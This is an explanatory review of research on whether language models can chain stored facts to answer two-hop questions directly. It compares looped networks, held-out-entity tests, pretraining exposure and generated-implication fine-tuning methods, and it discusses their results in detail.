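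Zhang and colleagues also tried real facts from Wikidata, written in natural language. Their looped GPT-style network got 79 per cent right when only the second fact was unpractised and 66 per cent when both facts were. To get enough examples, they had to choose facts centred on 100 unusually well-connected people, which gave 7.2 two-hop examples per practised fact. They note that an ordinary set of two-hop questions has only about 0.5.

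### When looping isn't enough

In all these small-network experiments, the loss covered only the final entity. A language model is trained to predict every word, which might change what it learns about chaining facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on short artificial sentences.

They also used a stricter test, with fully held-out entities. Their data describe two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The network learned all 10,000 facts individually, along with 10,000 conclusion-only two-hop sentences about the first world. The test questions were about the second world, whose entities appeared in no two-hop example.

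A plain looped network never answered more than 1.2 per cent of these questions correctly, whichever loss the researchers used. An ordinary eight-layer network did no better, and neither did DiscoLoop, a looped design whose developers had reported almost perfect results on a similar task. Zhang and Chen found that DiscoLoop could copy an answer from its first pass, which let it memorise the examples without learning to chain facts. When they blocked this copying in a simpler version of the task, DiscoLoop correctly answered at least 97 per cent of the questions about held-out entities, so success depends on small details of the design.

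The researchers then built a family of looped networks called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton network converts the bridge entity into the embedding of its name, as if the text had named the entity, and the second pass starts from that embedding. When trained only on the answers, two of the three versions reached 98 to 100 per cent on held-out entities and stayed there.

To check whether the embedding mattered, they passed on the raw internal state instead. Accuracy on held-out entities dropped to 3 per cent or less, although the state still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9 per cent of the time. This is the clearest evidence that finding Piet internally isn't enough, and that the network also needs to represent him in the form in which it learned facts about him.

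### Losing the skill while keeping the facts

Training on every word gave less stable results. One of the two successful versions of Baton now stayed at zero. The other peaked at 78 per cent on average but fell to 49 per cent by the end of training, with final scores between 14 and 86 per cent over six runs.

The network retained the facts during the decline, and at the end it still correctly answered every question about a single fact from the second world. Zhang and Chen found that it also still identified the bridge entity internally for at least 78 per cent of the questions in each of 18 runs with three variants of this training, and for at least 86 per cent in all but one run. Supplying the right bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 points. The network was mainly losing the second step, and only for held-out entities.

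Recall is not the bottleneck in this case. Hu and colleagues could only infer from final answers whether recall had failed, whereas Zhang and Chen checked the intermediate result and replaced it where it was wrong. Because Zhang and Chen's network is tiny, their result shows that such a failure is possible but not that it happened in LLaMA2-13B-chat.

Part of the cause seems to be training the model to predict the next relation. After "Ann's closest friend's", a model that trains on every word has to predict what comes next, perhaps "birth year" or "employer". The training sentences contain only some of the possible continuations, and the network can lower its loss by memorising which ones. The researchers removed this incentive by replacing the actual next word with equal probabilities for all the possible ones, but accuracy still declined. When they also dropped that prediction from the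 loss, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent in all six runs. With ordinary training text, dropping it raised the average peak from 78 to 96 per cent and delayed the decline, but accuracy still fell to 61 per cent by the end. They don't know how learning to predict the next relation damages the second look-up.

### Why looping succeeded in one study and failed in another

Zhang and colleagues' looped network answered most questions that combined two unpractised facts, while Zhang and Chen's answered almost none. The most obvious difference between the studies is the number of worked examples. This table compares plain looped networks trained only on the answers.

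| Study | Two-hop examples per practised fact | What the examples left out | Result when both facts were unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | Single facts | Improved, but slowly |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | Single facts | Improved, faster with more passes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.2 | Single facts | 84 per cent, or about 60 in the appendix |
| Zhang and Chen | 4 | Whole entities | At most 7.2 per cent |
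| Zhang and Chen | 2 | Whole entities | At most 1.2 per cent |

The table fits the idea that looping needs many examples per fact. With few examples, memorising them takes little storage, so the network is less likely to learn the general solution. Zhang and Chen suggest this explanation too. When they doubled their examples to four per fact, the looped network answered every kind of new question about the first world, but hardly any about the second.

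However, the studies also differ in their held-out entities and training length. An entity with one unpractised fact has usually served as a bridge in other examples, so the second pass has already learned to work with it. Zhang and Chen's held-out entities had never served as bridges. Going by the reported step counts and batch sizes, Zhang and colleagues' looped network went through its data about 16,000 times, and Zhang and Chen's 3,000 times. Kohli and colleagues' network needed about 7,000 passes through its data with the same number of loops.

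Zhang and Chen's first world contains 50,000 possible two-hop questions, or ten for each fact. They could therefore train the same network on seven examples per fact without changing anything else. If it still failed, the cause would have to be the held-out entities, the length of training or the format of the sentences.

### From small networks to large models

These networks are small, and most of their data consist of meaningless symbols. Zhang and Chen's looped network has 3.4 million parameters, and every sentence in its data follows one of two templates. A large pretrained model has many more layers and has been trained on facts in many combinations. Its upper layers may therefore already contain many useful facts, which would help explain how Gemini 3 Pro can answer many two-hop questions about long-known facts directly.

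Large models may not follow the strict sequence either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that for a substantial share of questions, researchers could detect the final answer in Llama 3 at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. This became more common as the number of hops grew, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had to work through the steps in order. The model may have learned a shortcut from the question to the answer, or it may represent the bridge entity in a form that the detection method misses. Either way, detecting entities layer by layer does not reliably show how a large model reached its answer.

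New facts can also end up in the right layers without any worked examples, as they did when Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7b facts about real cities. So the small networks' inability to use an unpractised fact as the second fact doesn't extend to every pretrained model. The small networks began with no knowledge, whereas a pretrained model's upper layers may already be able to store a new fact about a familiar city.

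### Why written steps avoid the problem

Once a model has written Piet Marrow's name, the next forward pass starts from the bottom layer with that name in its input, so the model can use every layer to look up his birth year. The name is also in ordinary text, the form in which the model learned facts about Piet. Writing the step down therefore solves both the problem of layer order and the problem of form without requiring a new kind of network.

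Earlier researchers had trained small networks on step-by-step examples with the same kind of data. Zhang and colleagues report that this brought accuracy close to 100 per cent when both facts were unpractised, higher than their own looped network achieved when answering directly. The network only had to learn from the examples to write the bridge entity before answering, not to create a copy of each fact in its upper layers.

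Filler text doesn't have this effect, because it never names Piet and sends nothing back to the lower layers. Layer order alone therefore can't explain why counting to 300 helped some large models answer two-hop questions. The extra words may let the model try the first look-up several times in parallel, so that one try finishes early enough for the second look-up.

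## Which facts the training examples cover

In the small networks, conclusion-only examples gave the upper layers a usable copy of a fact only if some example used that fact. A broader version of this explanation, which doesn't depend on layers, is that the examples teach a model conclusions about the people they mention but not a rule it can apply to the other facts stored in its weights. If so, more examples would help only by covering more of the facts.

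This explanation applies to direct answers. Models that wrote out their steps could usually answer questions about people who weren't in the examples, as long as the models could recall the facts.

### How memorising lowers the loss

Suppose a training example asks when Ann Corvell's closest friend, Piet Marrow, was born, without naming him, and gives only the answer, 1994. The network is rewarded for answering correctly whether it looks up Marrow's birth year or has just memorized 1994 as the answer to that question. The loss also covers only the people in the examples, so training doesn't penalize the network for failing on anyone else.

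The network probably also memorises answers before it learns to chain facts. Memorising 1994 as the answer to the question lowers the loss immediately. A partly learned chain that finds Piet Marrow but can't yet look up his birth year barely lowers it. Once the network has memorised the examples, little error remains to push it towards the full chain. Wang and colleagues' networks learned the full chain only with very long training and many examples per fact.

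### Half a population left out

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested how well such training generalizes by leaving half the people in their dataset out of the examples. They adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's design, using 100,000 invented people with five shuffled biographies each, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question asks for the birthday of somebody's friend.

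The researchers split the people into an exposed group and a held-out group of 50,000 each. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group. Only people in the exposed group could appear in text that combined two facts, whether as the subject, the bridge entity or the answer. People in the held-out group appeared only in biographies.

In the basic version, the researchers pretrained a GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters on only the biographies. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on questions about single facts and on conclusion-only two-hop questions about exposed people. The network recalled all the single facts about the exposed group and 93 per cent of those about the held-out group. But it directly answered only 8 per cent of two-hop questions about the exposed group and 1 per cent of those about the held-out group. A fuller table in the appendix gives 1 per cent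 for both. A network six times as large did no better on held-out people.

With LoRA, the network could hardly even memorise the conclusions. When the researchers let fine-tuning change every weight, the network correctly answered 99 per cent of two-hop questions about the exposed group. But its recall of single facts about the held-out group fell to 1 per cent, and it would have needed those facts to draw new conclusions.

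### Adding the combined facts to pretraining

Fine-tuning may come too late, so Karmim and colleagues also added combined facts about the exposed group to the pretraining text. They tried nine mixtures, some with ordinary sentences and others with triples, a compact notation that lists an entity, a relation and a value. Some mixtures left out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", so their examples were conclusion-only. Others named it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", which is close to a very short step-by-step example.

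This table gives the percentages of correct answers after fine-tuning. The exposed people in it did not appear in the fine-tuning questions, and all answers were direct.

| Combined facts added to pretraining | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without the bridge entity | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| Sentences naming the bridge entity | 2 | 2 | 89 |
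| Triples without the bridge entity | 71 | 1 | 40 |
| Triples naming the bridge entity | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| All four | 76 | 1 | 82 |

Accuracy for the held-out group stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine conditions. Recall of single facts about these people also suffered in some conditions, probably because the combined facts took up most of each training batch, leaving less room for biographies. But poor recall can't explain the failure, because the network answered none of the questions about held-out people correctly even when it could recall both facts. The evidence is even clearer for a Llama-style network of the same size. After training on triples without the bridge entity, it recalled 99 per cent of single facts about held-out people and answered 77 per cent of two-hop questions about exposed people, but only 1 per cent of two-hop questions about held-out people.

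Naming the bridge entity made the text useless for direct answers, probably because the network had already learned where Delia Crane was born. Once her name appeared in the sentence, the network could predict "Ashford" from her biography, so it did not have to connect Ashford with the phrase "Marcus Halloway's friend". Such text might still have helped the network write out its steps, but Karmim and colleagues tested only direct answers.

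### Did the exposed group show reasoning?

Karmim and colleagues describe the scores of 54 to 76 per cent as transfer to unseen questions. The questions were new in fine-tuning, but their answers may well have appeared in the pretraining text. The exposed group has 800,000 possible two-hop questions, and the sentences without a bridge entity added about 70 million tokens of unique text. That is nearly 90 tokens per question, enough to include each answer several times. If the answers were there, the network needed only to recall a single fact, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford".

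Two results in the appendix also suggest that the network was not chaining facts. In the best condition, it could name exposed people's friends and enemies only about 60 per cent of the time, yet it answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions that went through them. It also did no better on questions for which it could recall both facts, answering 60 per cent correctly. A network that chained the facts should have done better on those questions. The evidence is only suggestive, because these figures are hard to reconcile with the main table, where recall of single facts about the same people is 99 per cent.

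Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts, and their results support this. They also make a broader claim, that a model must see combined facts in pretraining to answer two-hop questions directly, which the experiment can't establish.

One problem is that memorising was unusually easy. Each exposed person has eight facts, so there are 400,000 facts and 800,000 two-hop questions, or two questions per fact. Wang and colleagues' networks learned to chain facts with 7.2 examples per practised fact and very long training. Karmim and colleagues call their setting favourable because combined facts made up 70 per cent of the text, but repeating the same conclusions doesn't raise the number of different conclusions per fact.

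The design also held out the friend of every held-out person, so no test combined a friendship that no worked example had used with a birthday that some had. Zhang and colleagues' network answered more than 80 per cent of such questions. Llama, too, could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language, although no text had combined facts about Nadia. Giving some held-out people a friend from the exposed group would show whether the examples have to cover the person in the question or only the second fact, the friend's birthday.

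### How many examples are enough

A network trained on enough examples can do more than memorise. Yao and colleagues trained a network on profiles of 500 invented people, connected by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher", and on questions about them with answers that gave only the conclusion. It then had to directly answer test questions that combined the same people and relations in new ways.

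The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy on new questions passed 80 per cent. For two hops, they trained on half of all possible questions and didn't test whether fewer would work. The table shows how much training the longer chains needed.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that worked | Share of possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
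| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

The network needed a smaller share of the possible questions as the chains got longer, but the number of examples it needed still grew about tenfold with each hop. Accuracy also rose suddenly, from 6.3 per cent with a million four-hop questions to 100 per cent with two million.

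These results rule out pure memorisation, since the network answered questions that weren't in its training data. But every test question was about people the examples had covered thoroughly. In the two-hop task, each fact used as a second step appeared in about ten training questions. Yao and colleagues didn't test people who appeared only in profiles, so their success doesn't conflict with the failure on Karmim and colleagues' held-out group.

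To find out why longer chains need so much data, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of a four-hop question. The network then learned the task from 20,000 examples. They conclude that longer chains need more data mainly because there are more ways to combine relations (20ᵏ for k hops), and not because the chain contains more facts. However, the test doesn't fully isolate this cause. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same third person, so the network can memorise that jump and has only two hops left to work out.

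### When examples do reach new people

The best evidence against the coverage explanation comes from *Generalization or Hallucination?*, in which conclusion-only examples about a few people changed the models' answers about many others. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. In one version, the training data included which of five cities each person lived in, but the language of only one person in five. The models then had to predict the others' languages.

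The other versions used pairs with no real connection. For instance, everyone from a given country might use the same programming language. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the position of the right one, counting from zero. Ordering all ten at random would give an average position of 4.5. A model that ranked the five languages first, but in random order, would average about 2.

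| What the training data paired | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

For real languages, the models were almost perfect on people whose language they had never seen. They also applied many of the arbitrary pairings to new people, although some models did no better than guessing on the wrong languages. As few as four examples per pairing were enough.

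After training on examples of people who live in France and program in Java, a model may conclude that Raul programs in Java because he lives in France. The researchers count this as a hallucination. The conclusion doesn't follow deductively, but it is an understandable guess if everyone else in the training data fits the pattern. The experiment shows more about how readily models pick up such patterns than about whether they can draw conclusions that follow from stated premises.

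These examples work for new people because there are only five pairings of city and language, and the training data covers all of them. Once the model has learned to connect living in Paris with French, it needs only Raul's city to answer a question about his language, even though Raul is new. For real languages, the model had already learned the connection in pretraining. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every held-out person had a friend who was also held out, so learning where Delia Crane was born didn't help the model answer questions about anyone else's friend.

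### Two networks with the same training loss

*Generalization or Hallucination?* also includes a mathematical analysis of a tiny network that shows why low training loss alone doesn't settle whether a network has memorised its examples. The network has a single attention layer. If the attention is fixed, its score for an answer *a*, given a person *s* and a relation *r*, is proportional to

W(a, s) + W(a, r)

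where W is a table of learned numbers. The researchers compared a network that learned W directly with one that learned two matrices whose product is W. When the two matrices are large enough, both versions can represent exactly the same answers. In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairings, where one person in four had a stated implication, both reached zero training loss. Only the version with two matrices gave the right answers about the other people.

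The difference comes from which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find. For the single matrix, it tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. The entries that connect Raul with the languages affect no training example, so they are zero in this solution, and the network gives every language the same score for Raul.

For the product of two matrices, training favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This sum is lower when the columns for different people repeat the same few patterns. Raul's column already resembles those of other people in Paris because it contains the same city, and filling in French as well makes the resemblance closer. Under some technical conditions, the right answer beats each alternative by at least

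min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per pairing with a stated implication and m_test the number without one. With one and three people, this is about 0.58, compared with zero for the single matrix. The margin is positive if there is even one example per pairing, which fits the finding that a handful of examples was enough in large models.

A single attention layer can't carry out a general two-hop look-up, so the network succeeds by finding a shortcut, which works because many people share each pairing. This success is no reason to expect transfer when the second fact belongs to one particular person and no example has used it.

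### Training on what each fact implies

If examples mostly teach the conclusions they contain, an experimenter could generate examples for every fact the model is supposed to use. Several research groups have automated this. They put new facts in the model's prompt, where it reasons about them well, and have it write down what follows from them. They then add this text to the training data.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) first measured the gap this method was meant to close. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because too much text made the model less reliable. The test compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, so the model could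 not write out its reasoning.

The model was nearly perfect at reversing facts about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse* when those facts were in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right. The training data also contained facts about other celebrities in both orders, but these examples gave only the conclusions, without the reasoning, and again didn't help. On syllogisms built from nonsense words, with premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning and much better with the premises in its prompt.

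Lampinen and colleagues generated additional text to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase or reverse each sentence on its own. In a separate prompt, they supplied the whole training set along with one document and asked for everything that followed from combining them. The resulting text contained conclusions and sometimes the reasoning behind them.

Fine-tuning on the original facts and this text nearly solved the celebrity reversals. It also improved results on the syllogisms and on a more realistic set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, often beyond what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt. Results improved much less for categories when the training data stated only which larger category they belonged to. The model also had trouble with these categories when the facts were in the prompt, so it may not have generated good training text about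 them.

### Checking the conclusions first

A model can make mistakes when it writes its own training data, so *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) adds a checking step. The method prompts a model for statements that follow from a text and others that contradict it, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and chooses the most probable set of judgements with no contradictions. It then fine-tunes the model on the statements judged true. If the original fact comes from a trusted source, the check only has to discard statements that don't fit it.

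The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with invented changes to real-world facts. For example, they might replace the British prime minister and then ask for the name of the prime minister's spouse. Results were best when they first asked the model for related facts it already knew, then asked what followed from the change. They turned the model's conclusions into short questions and answers, so most of the training examples gave only the conclusion.

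The table gives the percentage of multi-hop questions answered correctly. The last row shows the results of using both the direct implications and those that draw on related facts.

| Training data | 10 changes | 100 changes | 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Implications that draw on related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Both sets of implications | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

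The method clearly helped, but its advantage shrank as the number of changes grew. The score for ten changes is uncertain because it averages three runs of 30 questions each.

The gains on reversed facts depended on the material. Accuracy rose from 2.2 to 48.3 per cent for naming a famous child from the parent's name, but only from 3.7 to 10.7 per cent for naming a person from a description that had followed the name in training. Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt and pointed out that one written for reversals could have generated all the test answers.

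### Questions the model writes for itself

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) compared different kinds of generated text. They invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about them. One item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and to answer one of the questions, a model must compute the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They tested their approach, System-2 Fine-tuning, on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes.

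A model first read each news item and generated paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers. To produce the questions and answers, it wrote questions about the item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt. Training on the questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and coding, the larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the news in their prompt, but a clear gap remained in other subjects. Because the test allowed long responses, a model could work through a calculation in writing, so these results are not strictly about direct answers.

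The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers put the news item before the generated question and answer in the same training conversation. They suggest that the model could already predict the answer from the news item, so it had little left to learn. The same thing may have happened when Karmim and colleagues named the bridge entity. Lampinen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that generated text worked better when they split documents into separate sentences. If the aim is for the model to answer directly, training text that includes the premises may teach it less than text that leaves them out.

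### Reasoning done in advance

In all three studies, a model reasoned about facts in its prompt, and fine-tuning then stored the conclusions. At test time, the fine-tuned model could often answer by recalling one of these conclusions or something close to it. Lampinen and colleagues similarly say that the inferences were hidden in the original data and that the added text made them explicit. Reverse training works in much the same way, since it gives the model each fact in the direction a later question will need.

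None of this shows that the model became better at combining stored facts. To test that, researchers would have to generate consequences for half of the facts and ask about the consequences of the other half. None of the three studies did this. Karmim and colleagues came closest, and their networks learned nothing that helped with the held-out half. A large pretrained model might do better, but without this test, there is no reason to conclude from the gains that the training fixed out-of-context reasoning.

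Someone who only wants right answers may not care whether the model infers a conclusion or recalls a stored one. If a company updates a model with a few dozen facts and can predict what people will ask, storing the main consequences is sensible. This gets harder with more facts, because the number of possible conclusions grows much faster than the number of facts.

For the comparison task, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 420 people in the birth-year experiment form 87,990 pairs, and 100,000 people would form about five billion. With Yao and colleagues' 20 relations, each starting person has 400 possible two-hop questions, 8,000 three-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions. Most of these questions would never come up, but a developer would have to guess which ones will. Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications, so their method did not cover what follows from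 those implications.

Even a selective approach requires generating a lot of text. Park and colleagues generated 1,024 conversations for each news item, so a million items would require about a billion conversations. Finding conclusions that combine several documents also requires putting those documents in the same prompt. Lampinen and colleagues could fit a whole small training set in the prompt, but no prompt would hold everything a large model has learned.

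Stored conclusions also go out of date. If Ann Corvell falls out with Piet Marrow and becomes closest to somebody else, every stored conclusion about her closest friend may be wrong, and the developer would have to find and replace them all. A model that combined the facts when asked would need to learn only who her new closest friend is.
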